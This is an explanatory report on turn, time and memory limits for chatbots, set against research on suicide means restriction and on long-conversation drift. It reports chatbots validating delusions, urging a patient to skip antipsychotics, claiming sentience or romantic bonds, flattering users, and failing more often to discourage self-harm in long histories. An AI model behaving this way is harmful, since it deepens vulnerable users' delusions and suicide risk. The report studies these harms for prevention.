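# Turn limits, time limits and memory limits as harm reduction for chatbots

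## What conversation limits are and what they are meant to prevent

Conversation limits restrict how long a person can talk with an AI chatbot, or how much of the conversation the chatbot can use later. Some cap the number of messages before the user has to start a new conversation. Others cap the minutes per sitting or per day, and still others stop the chatbot from using old conversations in new ones. Microsoft capped conversations with its Bing chatbot in 2023. From July 2027, a California law will require default time limits for children who use companion chatbots, meaning chatbots that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship over time (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026).

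These limits are meant to prevent harm that builds up slowly. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) describes a minority of users who drift over days or weeks towards delusions or a suicidal crisis. One was a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025, after months of conversation with ChatGPT and more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has estimated that about 0.15% of its users, more than a million people, show signs of severe mental distress such as suicidal thoughts or delusions. The estimate does not show how many of them became distressed because of a chatbot.

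The obvious model for conversation limits is means restriction, which prevents suicide by making a lethal method harder to reach, for instance with a barrier on a bridge. It relies on the fact that suicidal crises are often short. In an interview with Psychiatric Times (2025), Dr Whiteside likened suicidal thinking to tunnel vision and said that people in that state do not realise how unlikely they are to feel as strongly in a few days, or even hours. A barrier protects them during that time without anyone having to notice them or talk them out of it.

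A cap on conversation has the same attraction, because it works without judging how dangerous a message is. Chatbot companies already try to detect dangerous messages, but they miss some. OpenAI conceded in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its classifiers, the programs that flag harmful content, sometimes underestimate how severe a message is. A clock or a counter avoids that problem, but it only measures length, and length can only cause harm through its effect on the chatbot's replies or on the person reading them.

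### How a chatbot uses the earlier conversation

A chatbot's replies come from a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Chatting changes the context, the text the model receives when it writes a reply, but does not retrain the model. *Context windows*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, explains that on every turn (one user message and the chatbot's reply to it) the software sends the model the whole conversation so far plus the new message. The fortieth reply therefore depends on the thirty-nine earlier turns. Starting a new conversation removes those turns from the context.

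The context has a maximum size. For Anthropic's leading models it is a million tokens, or word fragments, which is about three copies of *Moby-Dick* according to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*. People who reached the maximum in 2024 or 2025 often had to start over, so it acted as an unintended turn limit. That limit has largely gone, because when the context fills up, the app now has the model summarise the conversation and replaces the older text with the summary. On paid plans with the right settings, this lets most conversations continue indefinitely, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans*. A company that wants conversations to end now has to set a limit deliberately.

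Many chatbots have persistent memory, meaning that they use information from past conversations in new ones. How much a new conversation resets therefore depends on the memory settings. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources, and warns that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it.

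### Two routes to harm

Long conversations can lead to harm because the model's replies can move away from the behaviour the company intended as the context grows, a change known as long-conversation drift. In August 2025, OpenAI gave the example of a user who mentions suicidal intent early in a conversation. The model may correctly give a hotline number at first, but many messages later it might give an answer that violates the safeguards. Anthropic describes a more general loss of accuracy and recall as the context fills, which engineers call context rot.

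*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a feedback loop can also cause drift. Companies train chatbots partly on human ratings, and raters like to hear that they are right, so the models tend to agree with their users. When a user voices a suspicion, the chatbot validates it. That validation becomes part of the context and shapes the next reply, which strengthens the user's belief further. A long exchange in which user and chatbot reinforce a false belief in this way is a delusional spiral.

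To test the idea, Dohnány and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4o-mini talk to each other for ten turns, one playing a user with some degree of paranoia and the other a chatbot with one of six personas, from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Over 300 simulations, paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. This makes the loop plausible, but no human took part, the researchers set the chatbot's persona in advance, and they call many aspects of their proposal speculative. *DelusionEval* (2026) used 677 test conversations built from the real chats of 18 people who reported delusional spirals. Giving models more of the earlier conversation raised the rates of several behaviours associated with such spirals.

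The other route to harm is through the user's own behaviour, and it would exist even if every reply were impeccable. Hours with a chatbot take time away from other activities. Morrin describes people who use the chatbot compulsively, sleep badly, see less of others and think about little besides the chatbot, and notes that they can deteriorate in these ways without the chatbot ever producing an overtly unsafe message. People who stop seeing friends also lose a check on false beliefs, since a friend might have told them, for example, that the neighbours are probably not spying.

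So far, the evidence that more hours of chatbot use lead to more harm is modest. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week trial in which participants who spent more time per day with a chatbot ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended more on the chatbot, after adjustment for their starting levels. The regression coefficients were small (0.03 for loneliness, −0.05 for socialising, 0.10 for emotional dependence). The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, and some participants may have chatted more because their month was going badly. Light use may do no harm. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) summarises another trial, in which researchers encouraged 89 people to chat socially with a chatbot for at least ten minutes a day, and the participants' liking for human company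 increased over time.

The routes can reinforce each other. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the logs of people who said that chatbot use had harmed them, and found that conversations in which the chatbot used certain conversational tactics were twice as long as those without them. The tactics may have kept people talking, but a longer conversation also gives any tactic more chances to appear, so the correlation alone does not show the direction of influence.

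*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) reports a case that involved both harmful replies and long hours of use. A 19-year-old in treatment for a first episode of psychosis spent several hours a day, mostly alone in the evenings, with a chatbot he called Noah. Its replies repeatedly validated his belief that all chemicals are poisons and encouraged him to skip doses of his antipsychotic. Shorter hours would have freed some of his evenings without changing the advice he got, and better replies alone would still have left him spending every evening alone with a screen.

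### What each measure can reach

The main measures differ in what they count, and this decides which of the two routes they can affect.

| Measure | What it restricts | Effect on the context | Effect on hours of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn limit | Turns before the user must restart the conversation | Clears it, apart from what persistent memory carries over | None, if the user can restart at once |
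| Session limit | Time in one continuous period of use | None, if the user can reopen the same conversation | Breaks up long sittings; the daily total may stay the same |
| Daily limit | Total time in one day | Slows its growth but does not clear it | Cuts them, on that service |
| Memory limit | Information that passes from old conversations to new ones | None within a conversation; keeps new ones clean | None |

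Someone who chats for five hours every evening might, under a turn limit, go through a dozen conversations a night, each with a cleared context, and still get to bed at three. A two-hour daily limit would free three of those hours, but the person could reopen the same conversation every evening, and after thirty days each new reply would draw on sixty hours of talk, in full or in summary. A session limit would mainly help with the sleepless night, provided that the user cannot come straight back. Turning memory off does little for a person who never leaves one conversation, but if memory stays on, a turn limit can fail because the chatbot may pick up the old theme in the new chat.

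Clearing the context also removes earlier messages, which may contain warning signs that make a later, innocent-looking request alarming. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short safety notes that carry such signs from one conversation to the next for a limited time, separately from ordinary memory. Without something like these notes, a reset protects against drift but leaves the chatbot unaware of what the user said earlier.

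Limits on turns and time also vary in strength. The weakest form is a break reminder, a prompt to pause that the user can dismiss. ChatGPT shows these reminders in very long sessions. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) explains that a 2025 California law requires one at least every three hours for users the operator knows to be minors. A forced pause is stronger because the user has to wait before typing again. A hard stop ends the conversation or locks the service until the next day. Reminders and short delays are forms of friction, which means anything that makes continuing slower or more deliberate without forbidding it. Friction leaves the decision to the user, which is an advantage for most people but a weakness for compulsive users, whose ability to stop is in doubt.

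### Harm reduction, displacement and substitution

Harm reduction means lessening the damage an activity does without requiring people to give it up. The clinicians in the Noah case used the term for part of their approach. They and the patient agreed to delete the chat history, disable memory, restrict the chatbot to brief supervised tasks and make an in-person peer group his main support. Over about three months, his delusional conviction weakened. However, the clinicians had also moved him from tablets to a long-acting injection, and Palaniyappan and Krishnadas report that his stability closely tracked the injections, so it is unclear from this case what the limits contributed.

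Displacement happens when the same activity moves to another place, conversation or service, as when a user who reaches the daily limit on one chatbot opens another. Substitution happens when a different method or activity replaces the restricted one, as when a user locked out of a chat about a conspiracy theory at midnight turns to an online forum about the same theory, or goes to sleep. Displacement defeats much of a limit's purpose, while substitution can be good or bad depending on what the user does instead.

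### Three conditions for a limit to work

Restricting chatbots can reduce harm in the way that restricting lethal means does only if what is restricted causes the harm, the dangerous period passes, and the alternatives are less harmful or harder to reach.

Causation is much less clear for chatbots than for a bridge. Justifying a turn limit requires evidence that long contexts make replies worse, and a daily limit requires separate evidence that long hours make people worse. Long use may also be partly a symptom of illness. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* treats it as equally plausible that an existing psychiatric vulnerability leads people to use chatbots intensively, which then makes the illness worse. If so, a limit could still prevent the worsening, but the illness would remain. Research on this is limited. Diel and colleagues reviewed 119 articles, of which seven dealt specifically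 with psychosis, and they describe that literature as heavily conceptual.

Conversation limits seem better suited to short-lived harms than to long ones. If a suicidal impulse fades within hours, a pause of hours might outlast it, although much would depend on what the person does in the meantime. Delusional spirals run for weeks, and the young man's conviction took about three months to weaken even with medication. No session limit lasts that long, so at best it could interrupt the spiral repeatedly, and researchers would have to show that the interruptions help the person sleep, question the delusion or reconnect with other people.

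Dignum, Ericson and Tucker (2025) recommend time limits, daily caps and no memory in *AI Chatbots Are Not Therapists. Reducing Harm Requires Regulation*, but they concede that users may find workarounds or turn to unregulated providers that lack these safeguards. Switching to another chatbot is usually much easier than reaching another bridge after being stopped by a suicide barrier. For a person in distress at night, the alternative to the chatbot may also be no conversation at all. Morrin points out that imposed endings in psychotherapy are associated with poorer outcomes and that a dropped call to a crisis line can interrupt de-escalation, but stresses that this does not prove any specific chatbot rule harmful.

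## Suicide means restriction: how well it works and what people do instead

When a common and lethal method of suicide becomes harder to reach, deaths by that method usually fall. Total suicides often fall too, but by less, because some people go to another place or use another method. The extent of this substitution matters a great deal for conversation limits, because users can easily switch to another chatbot.

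### Why restriction can save lives

*Controlling Access to Suicide Means* (Sarchiapone, Mandelli et al., 2011) gives reasons why restricting means can prevent suicides, besides the shortness of most suicidal crises. People tend to prefer one method because others seem more frightening, painful or shameful. If that method is out of reach, a person may put off the attempt until the crisis has passed. Some people will switch methods anyway, but if the restricted method is highly lethal, more of them will survive, because the substitute is likely to be less lethal.

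Restricting a method of suicide can prevent deaths in either of two ways. Delay and people's preference for a particular method reduce the number who attempt suicide by another method, and fewer of those who do will die if that method is less lethal. A conversation limit might help by causing delay, but it is far from obvious that the next chatbot, or a forum, is less harmful than the chatbot the user has just left.

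An early study of New York City, which Sarchiapone and colleagues describe, suggests that the availability of suicide methods affects how many people die as well as how they die. The city's five counties had similar suicide rates for methods that were equally accessible in all of them, and the differences in their overall rates came from methods that were more accessible in some counties than in others. If everyone had switched to whatever method was available, the overall rates should have been about equal, although the counties may also have differed in other ways.

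The best-known evidence that crises pass comes from the Golden Gate Bridge. In *Where Are They Now?* (1978), Richard Seiden traced 515 people who were stopped from jumping there between 1937 and 1971. About 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. Most evidently did not go on to die by suicide anywhere, although opponents of barriers often argue that a person stopped at one bridge will go to another.

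However, they were not a random sample of the people who went to the bridge to die. To enter the study, a person had to hesitate long enough for someone to notice and step in. The study therefore missed the most determined people, but also the most impulsive, who may be the most likely to recover, so the bias could run in either direction. Everyone in the study had also been stopped by another person, and some presumably received psychiatric care afterwards. A barrier provides neither human contact nor psychiatric care, and the same is true of a chatbot's time limit, so it is hard to know how far the 94% applies to people stopped only by a barrier.

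Some people remain at risk for much longer. *Completed Suicide After a Suicide Attempt* reports a 37-year follow-up of 100 consecutive patients who had poisoned themselves in Helsinki in 1963. Suicides among them continued for almost four decades. This fits Seiden's result because a crisis can last hours while the underlying vulnerability lasts for life and leads to further crises. A permanent barrier will still be in place during later crises, but it restricts access only at that site.

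### What reviews of the research have found

*Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025) is an umbrella review, meaning a review of reviews. It covers 20 systematic reviews of 179 studies from 32 countries, and rates 12 of the 20 as critically low in quality. Most of the 12 lost marks because the reviewers had not registered a plan in advance or had not explained why they excluded each study, though some appeared before registration was common. The weakness of the underlying studies is probably more serious. Most compare deaths before and after a change, without random assignment, so anything else that happened at the same time could have affected the result.

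Barriers at jumping sites had the largest effects. The best-rated review to pool the results found that deaths at the sites fell by 91% (rate ratio 0.09, 95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.27). Ten reviews drew on the same 22 studies, so there is less evidence than the number of reviews suggests. Full barriers worked better than partial ones, and full-height doors on railway platforms worked better than half-height doors. Researchers found no sign that deaths moved from stations with platform doors to other stations, but the evidence came from few studies.

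A decline in suicides after a barrier goes up could be partly luck, since authorities tend to act after an unusually bad period. *The effectiveness of structural interventions at suicide hotspots* (Pirkis, Spittal and colleagues, 2013) includes two cases that are hard to explain that way. At a bridge in Auckland, the authorities removed the barriers in 1996 and installed new ones in 2003. Nineteen people died there in the six years without barriers, and nobody died in the next four. At an English cliff, the authorities closed the access road for five months in 2001 because of a livestock disease. At the earlier rate of almost 16 deaths a year, six or seven people would have died there during the closure, but nobody did.

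Pirkis and colleagues also found the clearest evidence of displacement. Deaths at the restricted sites fell by 86%, but jumping deaths at nearby sites rose by 44%. Another analysis in the umbrella review, covering seven studies, estimated a similar increase of 46% at other sites, but with much less certainty. Its interval ran from a 16% fall to a 154% rise, so the increase was not statistically significant.

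The evidence that means restriction reduces total suicides is most convincing for pesticide bans. In the higher-quality studies, pesticide suicides fell by 28% to 61% and suicides overall by 7% to 45%. Bans worked better than licensing rules, which still let approved buyers obtain the product. One review covered five studies of measures that reduced access to pesticides without banning them. Only one of the five was large enough to give a useful answer, and it found no reduction in self-poisoning. This result is discouraging for break reminders, which also leave access open, but it comes from a single study.

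The UK's 1998 limit on the size of paracetamol packs was a milder measure, which made the drug harder to buy in quantity but did not ban it. Hospital admissions for self-poisoning fell by 11% to 31% in five of six studies, but findings on deaths were mixed. Sarchiapone and colleagues cite research showing that fatal poisonings with antidepressants, which the pack limits did not cover, fell over the same period. Some of the decline in paracetamol deaths may therefore be part of a wider trend.

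Evidence on firearm laws is weaker. Steeg and colleagues cite a recent review of 27 studies, nearly all of them American, that linked restrictions to fewer suicides, but the effects were small and the studies had significant limitations. Among young people, firearm suicides fell in five of six studies without a fall in total youth suicides. The reviewers thought this might be because few young people in those countries used firearms, so even a successful law would hardly change the total. US states that required background checks or waiting periods for handguns had lower firearm suicide rates, but this evidence had very low certainty. This limits what the literature can tell us about chatbots, because a waiting period is probably the closest thing in it to a forced pause in a conversation.

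Restrictions on toxic household gas produced the most mixed results. Gas suicides fell in all 13 countries with usable figures. Suicides by other methods then rose in eight of those countries, fell in two and did not change in three.

### Coal gas in Britain

British homes once used toxic coal gas, which suppliers gradually replaced with non-toxic natural gas. Between 1962–63 and 1970–71, gas suicides in England and Wales fell from 10.4 to 1.75 per 100,000 people, and suicides by all methods fell from 24.15 to 16.15 (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021, *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*). Gas suicides fell by 8.65 and the total fell by 8.0, so suicides by other methods rose by 0.65. On these figures, substitution offset at most about 8% of the fall in gas suicides.

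Advocates sometimes understate how much other methods replaced gas in this case, the most famous in the field. Miller and Bhalla (2010), in *An Urgent Need to Restrict Access to Pesticides Based on Human Lethality*, write that the British decline occurred without a compensating rise in other methods. That is nearly true of England and Wales in those years. But when Lim and colleagues compared roughly the year before the change with ten years after it, suicides by other methods there had risen by 28%. Substitution was much greater in Scotland, where gas suicides fell by 4.0 per 100,000 between 1962 and 1975 but total suicides fell by only 0.94, so a rise in other methods offset about three-quarters of the gain.

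The Netherlands had more suicides after the change than before. Gas suicides fell by 13.6 per million people between 1962 and 1973, while suicides by other methods rose by about 34 per million. Something besides substitution must have contributed to that increase, because otherwise each gas suicide prevented would have had to lead to about two and a half suicides by other methods.

National figures covering every method can reveal substitution, which counts from a single bridge cannot. But they also reflect everything else that affects suicide over a decade, as the Dutch case shows. Lim and colleagues think background trends explain most of the increases. Other lethal means became easier to obtain in the 1960s and 1970s, whether or not a country changed its gas supply.

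To test this, they compared 29 restrictions on gas, pesticides and medicines. They reasoned that if people switched methods one for one, plotting the change in suicides by the restricted method against the change in suicides by other methods would give a slope of −1. They found a slope of −0.06, with an interval from −0.25 to 0.14, and concluded that there was no sign of substitution. The test is weaker than it looks because their published equation predicts the first change from the second, which varied much more from country to country. That extra variation flattens the slope, so even complete substitution would probably have produced a figure well short of −1.

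### Pesticide bans in Sri Lanka

In the mid-1990s Sri Lanka had one of the highest suicide rates in the world, and most of the deaths involved pesticides. The government had begun banning the most toxic products in 1984. Knipe, Metcalfe and colleagues (2014) found in *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* that suicides by poisoning fell from 42 per 100,000 people in 1994–96 to 11 in 2010–12. The rate for the next most common method rose by much less, from 3 to 8, and over a longer period, from the mid-1970s to 2010–12.

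The hospital figures show how the bans could save lives without reducing attempts. Between 2004 and 2010, admissions for poisoning rose from 328 to 463 per 100,000 men and from 270 to 421 per 100,000 women. Over the same years, the proportion of pesticide patients who died in hospital fell by about half. Time limits on chatbots have no obvious equivalent to this fall in deaths among patients, since they make the chatbot less available without making it safer while it is in use.

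From 2008 to 2011 the government phased out three more pesticides. Knipe, Chang and colleagues (2017), in *Suicide prevention through means restriction*, used national police records to measure the result. The records cover every method, so the researchers could check directly for a switch to other methods. They projected the 2001–2010 trends forward and compared the projections with what happened.

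In 2015 there were 937 fewer pesticide suicides than the earlier trend predicted (interval 574 to 1,389) and 495 fewer suicides overall (interval 191 to 828). Suicides by other methods exceeded the prediction by 394 according to the paper's table, but by 645 according to its text. The table's figure fits better with the total. Even then, the three estimates do not add up exactly because each comes from its own statistical model. The bans prevented roughly twice as many pesticide suicides as suicides overall.

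The raw rate of suicide by other methods rose only slightly between 2011 and 2015, from 9.9 to 10.1 per 100,000. The estimate of several hundred extra deaths depends on the assumption that these suicides, which had been declining before the bans, would have kept declining. If the decline was about to level off anyway, there was less substitution than the model implies. Knipe, Chang and colleagues say only that some substitution may have occurred. Their evidence for a fall in total suicides is stronger, because the fall remained when they changed the comparison's start dates.

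### The Golden Gate net

Workers finished installing a safety net at the Golden Gate Bridge in January 2024. Shin and colleagues (2025) compared deaths at the bridge in three periods: from 2000 until work began in August 2018, during installation, and in the first year with the complete net. According to a summary by BMJ Group, the study's publisher, average monthly deaths fell from 2.48 before installation to 1.83 during it and 0.67 afterwards.

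Those figures correspond to about 30 deaths a year before the net and eight in 2024. KTVU's *Golden Gate Bridge suicide prevention net a success two years in* reports four deaths in 2025, none of them in the second half of the year. *89 Years of Innovation at the Golden Gate Bridge*, from the bridge's operator, puts the reduction in deaths at 87% for 2025. *Golden Gate Bridge Suicide Net Inspires New Federal Barrier Bill* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a Senate proposal to fund barriers elsewhere and research into which kinds work best.

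None of this shows how many people went elsewhere. Shin and colleagues could not assess whether people went to other sites or used other methods. Intervention counts offer only a hint. Staff, police or passers-by stopped someone 94 times in 2025, which SFist's *Two Years In, Golden Gate Bridge Suicide Prevention Nets...* (2026) describes as about half the annual average. That average presumably covers recent years, because there were about 99 interventions a year before August 2018. If fewer people in crisis now come to the bridge, some may not have attempted suicide at all, while others may have gone somewhere with no patrols.

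A commentator on MDedge, a news site for doctors, questions whether the net will reduce suicide overall, noting that many studies of barriers found no effect on the total suicide rate of the surrounding region. But the commentator adds that jumping accounts for only 1% to 2% of US suicides, so even a completely successful barrier would be hard to detect in regional totals. These studies therefore can't show whether barriers save lives overall. Only two of the studies that Pirkis and colleagues pooled measured total suicides in the city, and both found small decreases.

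### Calculating the net effect

A simple formula makes these cases comparable. Let *H* be the harm that a restriction prevents at its source, compared with what would have happened there otherwise. Suppose that a share *s* of the activity behind that harm moves elsewhere, through either displacement or substitution. Let *r* be the relative harm of the alternative, so that *r* is 1 if it is exactly as harmful as the original, 0.5 if it is half as harmful and 2 if it is twice as harmful. The harm that reappears elsewhere is then *H* × *s* × *r*, and subtracting it from *H* gives the net effect:

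**Net harm averted = *H* × (1 − *s* × *r*)**

If a restriction prevents 100 deaths at one place, and half of those people turn to an alternative that is 40% as deadly, 20 of them still die, so the restriction prevents 80 deaths overall.

The barrier studies provide numbers for this calculation. The 44% rise nearby can't be subtracted from the 86% fall at the sites, because the percentages apply to different starting numbers. The calculation needs counts of deaths, which Pirkis and colleagues had for both the restricted site and nearby sites in six cities.

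| City | Years observed (before / after) | Deaths a year at the site (before / after) | Deaths a year nearby (before / after) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bristol | 5 / 5 | 8.2 / 4.0 | 6.2 / 8.4 |
| Washington, DC | 7 / 5 | 3.6 / 0.2 | 1.7 / 2.0 |
| Augusta, Maine | 22 / 22 | 0.6 / 0 | 0.4 / 0.4 |
| Bern | 3 / 3 | 2.3 / 0 | 4.0 / 4.3 |
| Toronto | 10 / 5 | 9.6 / 0 | 9.0 / 15.2 |
| Dunedin | 10 / 2 | 1.3 / 0 | 0.4 / 0 |

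Across the cities, the sites had 196 deaths in a combined 57 years of observation before the restrictions and 21 in 42 years after them. Deaths at an average site fell from 3.4 to 0.5 a year, so the restrictions averted 2.9 a year. Nearby deaths rose from 2.8 a year (158 in 57 years) to 3.6 (150 in 42 years), an increase of 0.8. Dividing 0.8 by 2.9 gives about 0.27 for *s* × *r*, so 73% of the benefit would remain.

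This is too favourable, because the mix of cities changes. Augusta, where few people died, supplies more than half of the later years but well under half of the earlier ones, which pulls the later averages down. Comparing each city with its own past avoids the problem. If the earlier rates had continued, about 130 people would have died at the six sites in the later years, and about 106 nearby. The actual numbers were 21 and 150. So there were about 109 fewer deaths at the sites and 44 more nearby, which makes *s* × *r* about 0.40:

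**109 × (1 − 0.40) ≈ 65 deaths averted**

That is a 28% reduction in all jumping deaths counted in these cities, the same figure Pirkis and colleagues reached with their statistical model (interval 13% to 40%). On this estimate, displacement offsets about two-fifths of the barriers' apparent benefit.

Toronto raises the average. It accounts for 31 of the 44 extra deaths nearby, and about 65% of the benefit disappeared there, compared with about 21% in the other five cities combined. The true losses could be larger everywhere, because the studies could not detect people who travelled outside the area or used another method. They could also be smaller, because some of the increase nearby may have happened for unrelated reasons, as with the Dutch suicides after the change of gas.

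If 40% of the benefit were lost at the Golden Gate, the 26 fewer deaths in 2025 would become a net saving of about 16 lives. This is only an illustration, since nobody has measured displacement from the bridge. *Analysis of the cost effectiveness of a suicide barrier on the Golden Gate Bridge*, a projection made before the barrier existed, was a little more pessimistic. It estimated that a barrier would save about 286 lives over 20 years, after allowing for the lethality of other sites and for survivors who would later die by suicide. At 30 deaths a year, 600 people would have died at the bridge in that time, so the projection implies that a little over half of the apparent benefit would be lost.

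The estimate for Sri Lanka's second round of bans falls in the same range. The 394 extra deaths by other methods, divided by the 937 fewer pesticide deaths, give an *s* × *r* of 0.42, and using the total instead gives 0.47. For coal gas, the same calculation gives 0.08 in England and Wales and 0.77 in Scotland, assuming substitution caused the whole rise in deaths by other methods. We can't tell from the formula whether that assumption is right, but it shows how much the result depends on it.

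### When a restriction does more harm than good

Death counts give only the product *s* × *r*, not the two values separately. A loss of 40% could mean that 40% of people moved to an equally deadly alternative, or that 80% moved to one that was half as deadly. The distinction hardly matters for suicide prevention once the deaths have been counted, but it matters when applying the result to another field, because the new restriction may have a similar *s* and a very different *r*.

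If the alternative is no worse than the original, *r* is at most 1 and the net effect cannot be negative. At worst everybody moves, nothing improves and the money is wasted. Once the alternative is worse, a restriction can do damage. Suppose that it prevents 100 units of harm, that 80% of people move, and that the alternative is one and a half times as harmful:

**100 × (1 − 0.8 × 1.5) = −20**

Judged only by the restricted source, the restriction would still look like a complete success, because 100 units of harm would be gone, but 120 would have appeared elsewhere. The restriction breaks even when the share of people who move to the alternative is 1 ÷ *r*, where *r* is the alternative's harm relative to the restricted source's. If the alternative is one and a half times as harmful, the restriction increases total harm when more than two-thirds of people move, and if it is twice as harmful,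 when more than half do.

The people who switch to an alternative may also be the most determined or most unwell. If so, they may account for a disproportionate share of the harm, and counting how many people switched would understate how much of the restriction's benefit was lost. The formula also leaves out people who were never at risk. A bridge barrier costs them money and may block a view, but a limit on everyone's conversations could be considerably worse for them.

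Restricting access to suicide methods has mostly had a net benefit because the restricted methods are unusually lethal and many people do not look for another. With a daily limit on a chatbot, neither advantage is built in. If people switch to a similar chatbot, the substitute is about as harmful (*r* is about 1), and the benefit depends on how many people stop for the night instead, which experience with time limits in games can help estimate. If they switch to a service with weaker safeguards, the substitute is more harmful (*r* is above 1).

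With a turn limit, by contrast, users can usually restart at once, so *s* may be close to 1. The limit's effect then depends mainly on *r*, the harmfulness of a new conversation compared with the old one. A turn limit achieves almost nothing if chatbots behave no worse on the fortieth turn than on the first. If they get much worse, it could prevent a good deal of harm even though hardly anyone stops talking to them.

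## Whether chatbots become more harmful as a conversation lengthens

Some chatbots behave worse as a conversation grows. In the most carefully controlled test, a model given hundreds of earlier messages failed to discourage self-harm over a third more often than it did with a short history. But other harmful behaviours did not clearly increase, and some models become more careful as a conversation goes on. There is much less evidence on whether long use leaves people worse off.

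### Long conversations in real chat logs

The conversations of people who came to harm are an obvious place to look for an effect of length. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* analysed 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 such people. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. There were too many messages to label by hand, so the researchers had a language model check each one for 28 features, such as delusional thinking by the user or a claim to sentience by the chatbot. On a test sample, its labels matched the researchers' majority verdict 78% of the time.

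They then measured how long the conversation continued after each message, adjusting for how far along it already was. When either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. When the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, the rest was more than 50% longer.

Users also prompt these messages from the chatbot. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was far more likely than usual to do the same within the next three messages. The messages themselves therefore may not have prolonged the conversations.

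The logs also cannot show whether long conversations are riskier than short ones, because everyone in the study had reported harm. The researchers found participants through a survey, a support group and journalists, and they left out logs with no sign of delusions. Estimating the risk would require comparing these participants with heavy users who stayed well.

The logs are better evidence of what a turn limit would have changed. They contain 4,761 conversations, about 250 per person. The average length was 82 messages but the median was 14, so roughly half of the conversations ended within about seven turns, and most turn limits would not have affected them. Some participants also carried "their" chatbot from one conversation to the next. One had the chatbot write a ritual message to preserve its personality, then pasted it into many new conversations. Participants often feared that their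 chatbot would disappear, and the researchers thought this fear fed delusions about AI developers. A forced restart could make that worse.

### Replaying a conversation with more or less history

To isolate the effect of length, researchers have to vary it while keeping the user's message the same. *DelusionEval* does this with real transcripts from the same collection of logs. A model receives the transcript up to one of the user's messages and writes a reply, which a second model scores for 16 behaviours. The researchers then discard the reply and continue with the original transcript, so the reply doesn't change the user's next message.

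In the main test, each stretch of conversation has up to 20 messages. To test the effect of length, the researchers add up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation before that stretch. Suppose a user writes, late in a conversation, that she wants to die. The model answers this message once with a short history and once with a long one. In ordinary logs, someone who has written hundreds of messages may be more unwell than someone who has written ten, which could explain a worse reply. In a replay the message is identical, so any change in the reply has to come from the history.

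The researchers ran the length test only on GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026. The estimated changes in the table account for how often the chatbot in the transcript had already behaved the same way, so copying earlier replies does not fully explain them.

| Type of behaviour | Rate with no added history | Change per 100 added messages |
|---|---|---|
| Delusional content | 15.6% | About +4 percentage points |
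| Claims of friendship, romance or a unique bond | 11.1% | About +6 points |
| Discouraging self-harm or violence | 63.2% | About −4 points |
| Sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) | About 21% | No clear change |
| Helping with self-harm or violence | Under 1% | No clear change |

"Delusional content" is a broad category. With no added history, GPT-5.4 endorsed a delusion in only 1.2% of the relevant replies, but it took up themes such as awakening or consciousness in 41.1%. A rise in delusional content therefore doesn't necessarily mean more outright agreement with false beliefs.

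The result for self-harm is easier to interpret. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of cases with no added history and in 41.1% with 350 added messages, or about 175 turns. If everyone restarted immediately after reaching a turn limit (*s* = 1), and the new conversations went as well as those with no added history, the relative harm *r* would be roughly 30.0 ÷ 41.1, or 0.73. The limit would then prevent about 27% of these failures in very long conversations.

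Even that estimate may be too generous. The long-history test could only use stretches with 350 earlier messages, whereas the baseline used every stretch, so the two figures come partly from different conversations. The researchers repeated the analysis on a constant set of stretches for delusional content and for discouraging violence, but not for self-harm. The self-harm test also used conversations from only six people.

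Another difficulty is that GPT-5.4 inherited these histories from other models, mainly GPT-4o. The conversations might never have reached that point if GPT-5.4 had written the earlier replies. A replay also removes the feedback loop between user and chatbot, because the user cannot calm down after a better reply or become more convinced after a worse one.

The choice of model mattered more than the length of the history. With no added messages, GPT-4o produced delusional content in 50.3% of replies and Grok 4.20 in about 70%. If GPT-5.4's rate rises by four points for every 100 messages, it would be about 32% after 400 messages, which is still lower than the other two models' rates with no added messages.

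### Which users drift

Simulated users can react to what the chatbot writes, although a language model playing a troubled person may not react as a person would. In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) built simulated users from real people's Reddit posting histories. One group had posted at least 100 times in forums on subjects such as paranoia and hearing voices. The comparison group came from forums on subjects such as cooking and engineering. A small OpenAI model imitated each person using five posts, and talked for 34 turns with GPT-5 or a small Llama or Qwen model.

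A classifier scored each turn from 0 to 1 for delusion-related language. With GPT-5, scores trended up by 0.021 per turn in the first group and down by 0.013 in the comparison group. Results were similar for the other two models, and the pattern was the same in conversations of 20 and 50 turns.

If real users behave like this, long conversations are mainly a danger to people who already have such thoughts, and a turn limit for everyone would mostly interrupt conversations that were not drifting. As an alternative to a limit, the researchers also tried giving the chatbot the user's current score at every turn. With GPT-5, this changed the trend for the vulnerable group from a rise to a fall of 0.019 per turn. The chatbot tended to elaborate on the user's ideas when it didn't have the score, but became more cautious and moved towards neutral questions and support when it did.

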